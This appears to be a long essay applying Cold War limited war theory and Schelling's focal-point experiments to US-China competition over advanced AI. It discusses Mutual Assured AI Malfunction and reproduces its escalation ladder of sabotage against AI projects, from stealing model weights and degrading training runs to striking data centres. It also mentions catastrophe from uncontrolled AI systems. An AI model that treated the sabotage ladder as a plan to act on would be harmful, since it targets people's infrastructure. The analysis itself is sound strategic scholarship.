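# Limited war theory as an analogy for bounded AI competition

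## Limited war theory and the comparison with AI competition

A limited war is a war in which the belligerents restrict their aims, their means or both, although they could do more. Such wars are common. *Limited War*, an encyclopedia article of the 1960s, counts about fifty in the twenty years after the Second World War, and its first notable modern examples are the short dynastic wars of mid-eighteenth-century Europe. Limited war theory dates only from the 1950s, when a small group of American civilians, including William Kaufmann, Robert Osgood and Thomas Schelling, developed it. They wanted to know how two states that could destroy each other might fight over something less than survival and still hold back. The competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI), along with the cyber operations that AI makes easier, raises a similar question about whether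 the rivals can keep competing hard without making the most dangerous moves.

### Massive retaliation and its critics

Limited war theory began as a reply to the policy that became known as massive retaliation. From 1950 to 1953 the United States fought North Korea, and then China, without using nuclear weapons and without winning, and the Eisenhower administration wanted no more wars like that. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech he gave as Secretary of State, Dulles (1954) justified the alternative largely by its lower cost. If the United States met every attack at the time and place and by the method the enemy chose, its forces had to be ready for every climate and every weapon. Security spending had already passed $50 billion a year, and the projected deficit for 1954 was $11 billion. The administration had therefore decided to rely mainly on a great capacity to strike back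 at once, "by means and at places of our choosing". Dulles kept a place for local defence, but people heard a threat to answer even a local attack with nuclear weapons.

He also thought the idea had already worked in Korea. He said the enemy agreed to the armistice because it feared the fighting would soon spread past the limits it had chosen. On this view, an aggressor picks limits that suit him, and a defender who respects them helps the aggressor.

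The weak point was credibility, and American officials had seen it before Dulles spoke. Skynner's *The Concept of Limited War in American Strategy* (1989) points out that NSC-68, a 1950 review of security policy, had warned that small Soviet moves at the edges could leave the United States to choose between giving in and starting a global war. Kaufmann, then at Princeton, took up the problem in "The Requirements of Deterrence", a 1954 memorandum that reached a wider public two years later in *Military Policy and National Security*, a book he edited. He argued, roughly, that a threat deters only an enemy who believes it. To carry out this one, the United States would have to bomb a country that could bomb it back, risking its own cities over a place like Korea or Indochina. No enemy would expect an American president to do that. The threat might still prevent an all-out attack, but it did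 little to prevent small ones, and a country that had cut its other forces to pay for it would have no suitable way to respond to them.

Weigley (1973), in *Strategies of Deterrence and of Action*, partly excuses Dulles because of the timing. When the administration announced the doctrine, the United States could still devastate the Soviet Union without suffering much in return, but by 1955 it was losing that advantage. The doctrine had also failed an early test in 1954, when Dulles could not use the nuclear threat to prevent a Communist victory in Indochina.

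Some theorists did defend massive retaliation. In *The Calculus of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kaplan (1958) argued that Dulles had come closer to an adequate theory than most of his critics, and that the threat of a nuclear counterattack was the best strategy against aggression. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Do We Need Unlimited Forces for Limited War?* (1959) similarly argues that forces built for general war do more to deter a major local attack than forces built to meet it where it happens. That may be true, but an argument about deterrence gives little guidance once a local war has begun. Kaufmann addressed that situation in "Limited Warfare", another chapter of his book.

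*The Development of the American Theory of Limited War, 1945-63* (Cannon, 1989) summarises that chapter. Kaufmann thought an enemy would accept American terms only if American forces blocked him on the battlefield, he was losing more in the fighting than the United States was, and he expected the same result from whatever mode of combat he tried next. Kaufmann therefore argued that the United States should resist quickly, avoid widening the theatre or adding new types of weapons, and show by its actions that it meant to keep the conflict narrow. It should aim at attrition, so that the enemy gave up because fighting on seemed futile. The third condition matters most here because it explains why a limit might hold without goodwill, since an enemy has no reason to cross it if he sees nothing to gain by escalation (an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict, especially by crossing a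 limit observed until then).

### Osgood: aims before means

Osgood, a political scientist at Chicago, gave the theory its general form in *Limited War* (1957). He started from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's principle that war is a continuation of policy. He thought Americans had forgotten it. They treated war and peace as opposite conditions, and once at war they pursued total victory and neglected the political purpose. His survey of earlier periods in which governments had kept wars small led him to his main claim, that "the decisive limitation upon war is the limitation of the objectives of war." A state that asks for little gives its enemy less reason to resist with everything it has. Limits on means then follow from what Osgood called the economy of force, the principle that a state should use no more force than its objective requires, and only in proportion to what the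 objective is worth. He added that limited war would be just as desirable without nuclear weapons, which only made the matter urgent.

A war can be limited in its aims, means, place or targets, and may be limited in some of these ways but not others. In Korea, the United States gave up its aim of uniting the peninsula by force and limited its means by not using nuclear weapons. The ground fighting stayed inside Korea, and American bombers limited their targets, generally sparing the airfields just across the Chinese border. Schelling tried to use focal points to explain how two enemies who were barely speaking came to observe the same limits. Focal points are outcomes that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to expect them.

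Osgood's claim that aims are decisive needs some qualification. Warrington (1994), in *The American Approach to Limited War*, describes nineteenth-century cases that fit it poorly. For example, the United States used limited means to take more than half of Mexico's territory, which was not a limited aim. Warrington attributes this partly to the weakness of America's opponents, so Osgood's claim probably fits best where each side can hurt the other badly. In Korea, the Americans lowered their aims because the war was going badly, so their aims were partly a result of the fighting. Aims also differed among the belligerents, since the war was limited for the United States and China but close to total for the two Korean governments. A limit on aims is therefore less firm than Osgood suggests, because it can change during the war and the other side has to guess at it.

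The theorists disagreed about which means to exclude. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), Henry Kissinger proposed fighting limited wars with small nuclear weapons, which he expected to offset Soviet and Chinese manpower and win limited victories. Two successive Army chiefs of staff, Matthew Ridgway and Maxwell Taylor, thought such a war would need more troops, and Taylor wanted to rely mainly on conventional arms. Even so, the Kennedy administration adopted the general idea of limited war in 1961 under the name of flexible response, and soon applied it in Vietnam.

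### What Vietnam did to the theory

Rosen (1982), in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, made the main historical objection. He argued that Osgood and Schelling were theorists of diplomacy who had left out war, and that they treated limited war as a way of bargaining with an enemy through military signals. In his reading, their theory had no proper place for battlefield problems or domestic politics.

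His evidence comes mostly from the *Pentagon Papers*, the Defense Department's internal history of the war. In 1961 and 1962 American officials still discussed how to beat guerrillas, including how the South Vietnamese army patrolled and whether it held the ground it cleared. By 1964 the position in the South had become desperate. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had earlier estimated that it would take about 208,000 American troops to make a difference, and President Johnson was not ready to send them. Signaling required a smaller commitment. The State Department recommended sending twelve fighter aircraft to Thailand as a signal, although the embassy in Laos expected no significant effect on infiltration. Walt Rostow, the department's head of policy planning, complained that officials were giving too much thought to the damage they would do in North Vietnam and "not enough to the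 signal we wish to send". Intelligence analysts had already concluded that the bombing under discussion would not seriously reduce the enemy's ability to continue. Johnson went on to expand the bombing slowly, with pauses and offers to talk.

Rosen traced several failures to this way of thinking. Officials in Washington sent ground troops without first settling what they were for, and set no limit on their number until late 1967, while the President's advisers questioned the field commander about details of his artillery. Osgood had once written that a war of attrition would favour the United States because of its superior production. The officials who planned the bombing foresaw that a prolonged, intermediate policy would draw public criticism at home from both directions, but chose it anyway. Rosen thought that the full-scale bombing the generals wanted would have failed too.

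Cannon objected that this was unfair to the books. Osgood had written that "a measure of military success is the necessary condition" for reaching a war's political objectives, and he had discussed American attitudes to war at length. *War's Logic*, a 2021 study of American strategic thought, partly supports Cannon. It describes Osgood as wanting leaders to contain the passions of the public as well as the instincts of the military, which shows that he considered the public but not that he asked what it would tolerate. Cannon also concedes a good deal when he says that Kaufmann was the only one of these writers to approach the problems of the battlefield. Cannon seems right about what Osgood wrote, and Rosen seems right about what officials took from the theory.

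Weigley instead blamed the Army for never adapting its strategy to limited war. It had embraced the idea in the 1950s, when massive retaliation threatened to leave it without a role, but had changed only its weapons and tactics. In Vietnam its commanders set out to destroy the enemy's forces, as they had in the Second World War, and by February 1968 they had 495,000 troops there for the purpose. On this account, the ground war was hardly an application of limited war theory. Rosen's explanation fits the bombing of the North better, while Weigley's is a better fit for the fighting in the South. Both point to a gap in the theory, because the theorists had assumed that a government could make its own organisations fight the kind of war it had chosen.

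In *Limited War Revisited* (1979), Osgood concluded that Vietnam had severely challenged the strategy but had not displaced it. He thought the doctrine still prevailed, though it was perhaps less useful than before, and he doubted it most in the Third World. He also warned, in a passage that Cannon quotes, that an actual war may be as "inconclusive or misleading" a test of such theories as no war at all, since every war has its own combination of causes. That warning is reasonable, but it could excuse nearly any strategic theory after nearly any defeat, and a doctrine's survival in official thinking is poor evidence that it works. A better defence is that, although the United States failed to get what it wanted in Vietnam, the war never became nuclear, and American and Soviet forces did not go to war with each other. Vietnam discredited the claim that limited force, skilfully signalled, brings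 success, but it weakened the claim that rivals can keep a war within bounds less, and that second claim is the one that matters for AI.

### The comparison as an argument

Bounded competition is rivalry within limits that both sides observe, whether or not they have explicitly agreed on them. The argument for expecting AI competition to be bounded, by analogy with limited war, rests on four premises.

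1. The rivals share an interest in avoiding the worst outcome. In the 1950s this was general nuclear war. The premise behind American strategy, according to *The Anatomy of Deterrence* (1959), was that nothing a total war could win would justify its cost, and a large chance of ruin was enough to make the point. For AI, the counterparts are a war between great powers and a catastrophe from AI systems that nobody controls.

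2. Their aims are limited. The United States and China fought in Korea without trying to overthrow each other's governments. In AI the corresponding condition is that each state wants markets, military strength or prestige, and that neither is trying for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others.

3. They can recognise common limits. A border or the first use of a nuclear weapon is a salient threshold, a line between kinds of conduct, not degrees, that both sides can recognise and whose crossing both would notice. The candidates in AI include a type of system that neither state builds, a step in automating research that neither takes, and a class of targets that neither attacks through computer networks.

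4. Each can see whether the other keeps them. Armies that cross a river give themselves away. For AI, a government would have to judge from chips, data centres, published models, intelligence and the traces that an intruder leaves in a network.

If all four premises hold, the rivals can compete vigorously and still keep certain moves out of bounds without a treaty. The argument depends on whether the relation between the rivals resembles the one Kaufmann and Osgood had in mind, not on whether AI resembles a bomb. Critics of nuclear comparisons usually apply a different test. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, digital and hard to detect, and that private actors do much of the work. These facts matter to the argument through their effect on particular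 premises. For instance, difficulty of detection counts against the requirement that each side can see what the other does, but does not affect the shared interest in avoiding catastrophe.

The strategic works in Hatz's review draw mainly on deterrence, arms races and non-proliferation. One example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed condition in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Deterrence aims to prevent an act, whereas limited war theory concerns what the two sides still refrain from doing once a conflict is under way. Deterrence of an attack has failed once the attack comes, but one limit in a war can break down while the others hold.

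They can also call for opposite behaviour. Dulles wanted the enemy to worry that the fighting would spread, while Kaufmann wanted American forces to show by their conduct that it would not. In practice each depends on the other, since an enemy often respects a limit because it fears what would follow if it crossed it. But a state that wants its rival to keep a limit has to convince the rival both that it will respond if the limit is crossed and that it will hold back if the limit is kept.

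## How rivals settle on limits without negotiating

Before a state can persuade its rival that it will keep a limit, both have to know where the limit is. Enemies at war seldom negotiate this. Each may worry that an offer to talk will look like weakness, and a state that wants its enemy to fear a wider war may prefer to leave the limits unclear. Schelling, an economist, addressed this problem in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), later the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that rivals can still settle on limits through tacit bargaining, which means reaching an understanding through actions and shared expectations when communication is incomplete or impossible.

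### Coordination when interests agree

Schelling began with people who want the same thing, such as a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The wife will go where she expects her husband to go, which depends on where he expects her to go. They need a place so obvious that each can count on the other to think of it too.

Thomas Schelling tried coordination puzzles on an informal sample of a few dozen people. When they had to name heads or tails and won if they matched their partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet someone in New York City without an agreed place or time, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central. In another puzzle, two parachutists with identical maps had to find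 each other, and seven of eight respondents chose the bridge.

To be an obvious meeting place, a location usually had to be the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

### Coordination when interests conflict

Rivals have a harder problem because each prefers a different meeting place. In Schelling's simplest version, two players, A and B, choose heads or tails without communicating. They win money only if they match. Matching on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, while matching on tails reverses the two amounts. When both choose at random, each matching outcome comes up a quarter of the time, so each player can expect ¼ × $3 + ¼ × $2 = $1.25.

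In Schelling's sample, 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. Pairing every A with every B gives two heads in 240 of 484 cases and two tails in 42, so the average A earns about $1.66 and the average B about $1.25. Schelling noted that the players together did substantially better than chance, but the A's took practically all of the improvement. Even so, a B who resented this would not have gained by switching to tails, because against those A's heads was worth about $1.45 to him and tails about $0.82. He should choose heads whenever he thinks A is more than 60 percent likely to do so.

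A similar game had three players, who each held one of the letters A, B and C and won money only if all three wrote the letters in the same order. The player whose letter came first got $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Fourteen of the sixteen players who held C put C last.

The game closest to war used a map showing two opposing armies and a river. Each commander wanted as much territory as possible without a fight. Each had to draw the line his troops would occupy, knowing that the armies would clash if the two lines overlapped or left much of a gap. Fourteen of the 22 players on one side drew their line exactly along the river, as did most of those on the other side. The 15 players who avoided the river drew 14 different lines, and only 1 of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them succeeded. The map also had several roads, but nobody could tell which one the other commander would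 pick.

Schelling also found that he could spoil a focal point. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 owed a joint tax of $25, and each had to write down what he would pay. If the two offers fell short of $25, each would owe the whole amount. Seven of ten lower earners and five of six higher earners divided the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15. Schelling then added details such as family size and spending habits, and most players in both roles switched to an equal split. The extra facts, which he called noise, suggested other ways of dividing the tax, so the proportional one no longer stood out.

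These samples were small, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. Later controlled experiments have confirmed the results for common interests, but the results for conflicting interests look much weaker. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had players choose between options labelled X and Y. When a match paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, so a random pair would match 64 percent of the time. When a match paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, with the label deciding who got the extra ten cents, the matching rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

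*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews experiments that look more like a territorial dispute. Two players privately claim discs on a board, and both get nothing if they claim the same disc. The obvious rule is that each player takes the nearer disc. When the players had no conflict of interest, they secured 84 percent of the available money if they could use this rule, and 47 percent if neither disc was nearer to either player. When one disc was worth 6 and the other 5, the figures were 65 and 49 percent. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, the figures were 37 and 35 percent, so the rule barely helped. Hiding the payoffs did not help either, which matters because governments rarely know exactly what a limit is worth to the other side.

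Some of the evidence is more encouraging for states. Isoni and colleagues report that groups of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, and most decisions about war are made by groups. In a game they also describe, which has the same structure as Schelling's heads and tails, pairs reached one player's preferred outcome only 19 percent of the time. When that player could first send a nonbinding message, they reached it 96 percent of the time. Schelling had expected something like this, since he thought a proposal could coordinate two sides even if one never replied, as long as both knew that both had heard it and there was no competing proposal. A government that says publicly where it will stop may therefore be able to create a focal point by itself, perhaps one that suits it.

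### What a tacit limit has to look like

Schelling concluded that a limit rivals reach tacitly in a limited war has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives neither rival a reason to expect the other to stop at one point rather than another. He also concluded that they may have to accept a limit that is unfair to one of them, or a nuisance to both, because it may be the only one they can both find.

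His clearest example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. "No gas" is a simple rule that leaves no details to settle. Enemies could hardly have settled the details of more sensible rules without talking, such as gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. But simplicity was probably not enough, since Japan used gas against Chinese forces, which could not retaliate with gas.

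In Korea, water surrounded most of the battlefield, and the Yalu River marked most of the border with China. The 38th parallel had no physical existence, but everyone knew where it was, and Schelling thought it a powerful focus for a stalemate. But North Korean troops crossed it in June 1950, American troops crossed it that October, and China entered the war in force as the Americans approached the Yalu. The parallel gave both sides a place to stop, but the front settled near it only after the armies had fought each other to a standstill. This fits Kaufmann's view that an enemy accepts limits when he sees nothing to gain by going further.

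The same reasoning applies to the kind of help a state gives its allies. The United States gave France equipment for its war in Indochina but sent no troops, and others could recognise that as a limit. Schelling thought the United States could have added air support and others would still have understood that it was staying out of the ground war. Sending some ground troops would have been different, because others could not have told from the number of troops where the commitment ended.

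He also had an objection to Dulles that does not depend on credibility. A local attack happens in a particular place, and both sides can treat the boundaries of that place as a limit. If the defender retaliates somewhere else, by means of its own choosing, the enemy has to guess the new limits before deciding how to respond, and may have very little time.

None of this shows that limits are likely. Schelling said that Korea and the non-use of gas were more persuasive evidence for limited war than anything in his games. He thought the games were mainly useful for suggesting where to look for the terms of a limit.

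### Why small steps are hard to stop

A simple inequality, which is an illustration and not Schelling's, helps to explain why differences of degree cause so much trouble. A side keeps a limit when

g < p × L

where g is what it would gain by crossing, p is the chance that crossing makes all the limits collapse, and L is what it would lose if they did.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if the limits collapsed into general war, and would gain 10 from a large move. If the move crosses a line that both sides recognise, the chance of collapse might be 30 percent. The expected loss is then 30, so the state holds back. Now suppose there is no such line and the state can divide the move into ten steps worth 1 each. An enemy who tolerated the sixth step has little reason to risk general war over the seventh, so the chance of collapse might be only 0.5 percent for each step. The expected loss from a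 step is 0.5, which is less than the gain of 1, so the state takes it. After ten steps, the state has gained the full 10 with a total chance of collapse of about 5 percent.

Dividing the move works here because the small risks add up to much less than the large one. If each step carried a 3 percent risk, its expected loss would be 3 and the state would not take even the first. A salient threshold puts most of the risk on the first step. A single gas shell has little military value, but firing it breaks the limit of "no gas". If firing it gains 1 and still carries a 30 percent chance of collapse, the expected loss of 30 far exceeds the gain. Under a limit of one hundred shells, firing the hundred-and-first would carry much less risk.

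The game theorist Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, makes a similar comparison with a game of two rounds. In the first round, a player who is aggressive towards a friendly partner gains 2 by it. In the second, each player gets 5 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive. If both expect aggression in the first round to bring aggression in the second, an aggressor gains 2 now and loses 3 later, so it pays to be friendly. (In terms of the inequality, g is 2 and L is 3, so p has to be more than two-thirds.)

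Without a second round, each player does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, so a focal point can't sustain restraint. Focal points only help rivals choose among outcomes that each would stick to if it expected the other to.

Schelling returned to the small-steps problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In a passage that appears in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he asked why a state that had decided to use ten nuclear weapons would not use eleven, or twenty, or a hundred. He had already faced the problem in 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in Berlin. In a memo that President Kennedy read, he advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should choose them for what they signaled about risk rather than for the targets they destroyed. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay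 on Schelling's influence, quotes Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, who objected that if the Americans used three, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would answer with twelve, and sooner or later someone would decide to strike first in earnest. Nitze seems to have had the stronger argument, even by Schelling's own principles, because three, six and twelve differ only in degree.

### The nuclear threshold as a tradition

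By the late 1950s, the physical distinction between nuclear and other weapons was becoming less clear. The United States had nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and some people argued that they were just another form of artillery. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling largely accepted the technical point but argued that the distinction could still serve as a limit. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet border with Iran was much like the land a hundred miles south of it, yet everyone understood that crossing the border would change a war. He thought a limit held because of what both sides expected of each other. Nuclear weapons already had a tradition of non-use, and each side expected that the other might hold back even when the weapons would be useful.

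He suggested a test in which several people, each working alone, write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose a simple limit would match other people's answers, and that those who specified sizes, targets or rates of use would match few or none. He reported no results, so this remains a thought experiment, though the river game makes his prediction plausible.

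If the threshold is a tradition, governments can strengthen or weaken it. Schelling thought that an agreement to stop nuclear tests, or even a long discussion of one, would probably strengthen it. A government could weaken it by using nuclear explosives for earth-moving projects in poor countries, or by setting off real weapons to train friendly troops. Using a nuclear weapon in a limited war would damage the tradition far more, because nobody could rely on it in the next war. He therefore argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island off the Chinese coast, it should worry more about the precedent than about the island.

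Dulles wanted to weaken the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. Schelling later quoted him as saying that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) pointed to six decades without nuclear use, which he called a stunning achievement or, failing that, stunning good fortune. The record has since passed eighty years, but we can't tell from the record alone which it was.

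It also can't show that expectations caused the restraint. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2003) considers a normative explanation instead, in which leaders hold back at least partly because they think using nuclear weapons would be wrong. Both explanations could be right, but the difference matters to anyone hoping to achieve similar restraint elsewhere. Expectations can form around any conspicuous line, whereas the revulsion against nuclear weapons grew out of the bombing of Hiroshima.

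### The case against Schelling

Lebow (2006), in *Reason Divorced from Reality*, argues that Schelling reasoned in a political, cultural and ethical vacuum. People recognise signals and reference points only in a context, which comes from their history, culture and past dealings with each other. Lebow thinks Schelling mistook his own context, microeconomics and Cold War America, for a universal one.

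Experiments support part of this. In one study that Isoni and colleagues describe, Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that AI models often coordinate at least as well as people, but fail when the obvious answer depends on culture. Schelling recognised that prominence depends on "time and place and who the people are", but he did little to find out about the people involved when he wrote about actual adversaries.

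Lebow also says that Schelling misrepresented the two confrontations he relied on, the Cuban missile crisis and Vietnam. American threats were only part of what ended the missile crisis in 1962. The United States also promised not to invade Cuba and privately assured the Soviet Union that it would remove American missiles from Turkey. An account that concentrates on the threats makes coercion look easier than it is.

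American officials may have drawn that lesson. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, suggested that some of them saw the pressure on North Vietnam in 1964 as a repeat of their success over Cuba. He thought they had the comparison backwards, because North Vietnam was helping the insurgents in the South much as the United States had helped the exiles who landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the plans for graduated bombing came through John McNaughton, a Pentagon official and Schelling's friend and protégé. Schelling reportedly wanted to give the bombing three weeks to show results.

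This is a serious case against Schelling as a guide to coercion, but it does less damage to his account of limits. The bombing was meant to make North Vietnam give up something it wanted very much, and no focal point could have made that attractive. Rivals who keep a limit each have to prefer it to a wider war, and they need a focal point only to settle on the same limit. Lebow's argument about context still applies to how they find it. A line that looks obvious in Washington is not much use unless it also looks obvious in Moscow or Beijing, and Schelling had no method for checking whether it does.

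Schelling suggested that his reasoning applied well beyond war, to "restrained competition in every field in which it occurs", and he mentioned traffic jams and firms that follow each other's prices. He did not test the claim, and it probably needs some qualification. Rivals in a new field may have too many plausible limits to choose from. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, asked American students to coordinate on one of three names. When the names were two obscure presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When they were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, only 38 percent chose Shanghai, and the rest divided about evenly between the presidents. When another group was asked to pick the name that was different from the others, 92 percent picked Shanghai. The students trying to coordinate could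 presumably also see that Shanghai was different, but with three famous names to choose from they did no better than chance.

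## Whether the race to build advanced AI has recognisable limits

Before rivals look for a common limit, each has to prefer a limited competition to an unlimited one, and that depends on what they think the winner would get. The most alarming answers concern superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage it might bring. At the lesser level, a state could overpower others with something like a cyberweapon that wrecks a whole country's infrastructure, but its rivals would still have a working nuclear deterrent. At the greater level, which they call a strategic monopoly, the state would have a decisive strategic advantage because AI would defeat that deterrent too, perhaps by locating hidden submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defence work.

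In an intelligence recursion, AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

In Osgood's theory, limited aims keep a war limited, but a rival that expects the leading state to gain a strategic monopoly will think its own survival is at stake, whatever the leading state says it wants. The leading state also has less reason to hold back, because a monopoly would make the gain from crossing a limit enormous and leave nobody able to punish it.

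### Whether the aims are limited

Such an advantage may not be possible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a state would first have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a level it could bear. This would be difficult, since destroying 99 percent of a country's 600 nuclear warheads would still leave six. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a rival could steal the leading model, and that China was only about six months behind when they wrote.

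Another reason for doubt is that most wars since 1945 have been limited, and technical superiority has often failed to decide them. The United States had nuclear weapons and greater overall air power than its enemies in Korea and Vietnam, but it got a stalemate in Korea and failed in Vietnam. It was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union still took control of eastern Europe. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb such a technology often mattered more than its ability to invent it.

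The United States held back in Korea and Vietnam partly because it feared a wider war with China or the Soviet Union, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such fear. These wars give good reason to doubt that better technology wins limited wars, but they provide little evidence about how a state would act if it no longer needed to keep a war limited.

The race could be dangerous even if the advantage is impossible, because a rival only has to fear it. Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that an adversary may doubt three things: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China puts the chances of these at 30, 50 and 80 percent, which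 makes the overall chance 12 percent. If China counts subjugation as a loss of 1,000 and a preventive war that removed the danger as a loss of 100, war looks worthwhile, because the expected loss from waiting is 120. If American assurances reduced the last chance to 40 percent, the expected loss would fall to 60 and China would wait, so assurances can prevent a war without being fully believed.

Patell and Guest see two main difficulties. First, a promise made now has to hold after the balance of power has shifted. A government that breaks a public promise loses some reputation, but that loss is small compared with the gain from dominating the world. Second, intentions change, especially as power grows. American aims in Korea expanded within four months, once the United States was winning.

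They therefore also consider steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its adversaries' survival. These include writing sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, and using hardware mechanisms to avoid AI systems with certain capabilities. They think credible restraint would be difficult if everyone were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, suggested an easier step: the United States could reject "absolute versions of victory" and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. That would at least state a limited aim, but a later administration could drop it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience alongside mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience may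 be the most reliable of these measures, since a state that could survive its rival's breakthrough has less need to trust that rival.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on threats of sabotage instead of assurances. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed it, think the great powers are already in this position, and that governments should work to keep it stable. They give an example of an escalation ladder, which runs roughly as follows:

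1. Spies read an AI developer's internal messages and get into its staff's devices and its buildings.
2. Saboteurs work covertly. They steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), degrade training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them, or delete code.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or power plants physically.
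5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centres, or to threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat is plausible because large data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. They also want inspections, so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

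*Superintelligence Strategy* models Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking unilateral dominance in AI. The paper invokes Herman Kahn, the strategist who popularised escalation ladders. MAIM shares concepts with limited war theory, but the paper presents it as a form of deterrence. MAIM's escalation ladder contains some salient thresholds. A missile strike on a data centre, for example, is unmistakably different in kind from hacking it. The line between covert and overt sabotage is weaker, because it depends on whether the victim notices and what it says in public. Rivals might therefore find it easier to limit how they fight over AI than to limit what they build.

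Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would carry out the threat. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. To show how far a frightened state might go, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

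Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They hope only that MAIM will delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can set up something more verifiable. The game models in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly support their view of the race. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or possible pre-emptive strikes made the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, since the second round made restraint worthwhile in Myerson's game. When the models also included shared risks, such as misuse of AI, conditions for cooperation could appear.

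### The threshold objection

MAIM also needs a recognisable line so that each side knows what will provoke sabotage. The argument that no such line exists has several steps, which come from different authors.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development contains nothing as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. If the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, China has to decide how much progress is too much. They call this version of the small-steps problem a "salami slicing problem". No single model improves on the last by enough to justify a war, but the combined improvement from twenty models might.

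A commenter on their article defends MAIM by arguing that the gap between two states' AI capabilities matters more than the absolute level either has reached. That seems right, but it makes a line even harder to draw, because the gap depends on what both sides do. A state could cross the line because its rival had slowed down.

The available measures are poor guides to danger. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Benchmark scores are no better as a limit, because developers can withhold an unreleased model's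 results and a test stops being informative once most models pass it.

The article proposes tracking many more indicators, including talent and energy, as a remedy. This would probably improve each government's private estimate of what its rival is doing, but it would make it harder to find a limit that both sides would recognise. When Schelling gave his players extra facts about each other, they lost their obvious way of dividing a tax bill. Similarly, a government with a dozen indicators has no reason to expect its rival to pick the same one.

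Even a good line would be hard to monitor. AI Frontiers describes American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new architecture. The Modern War Institute essay compares this with 1949, when aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some American officials still doubted the evidence. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence, and suggests that people may recognise it only gradually.

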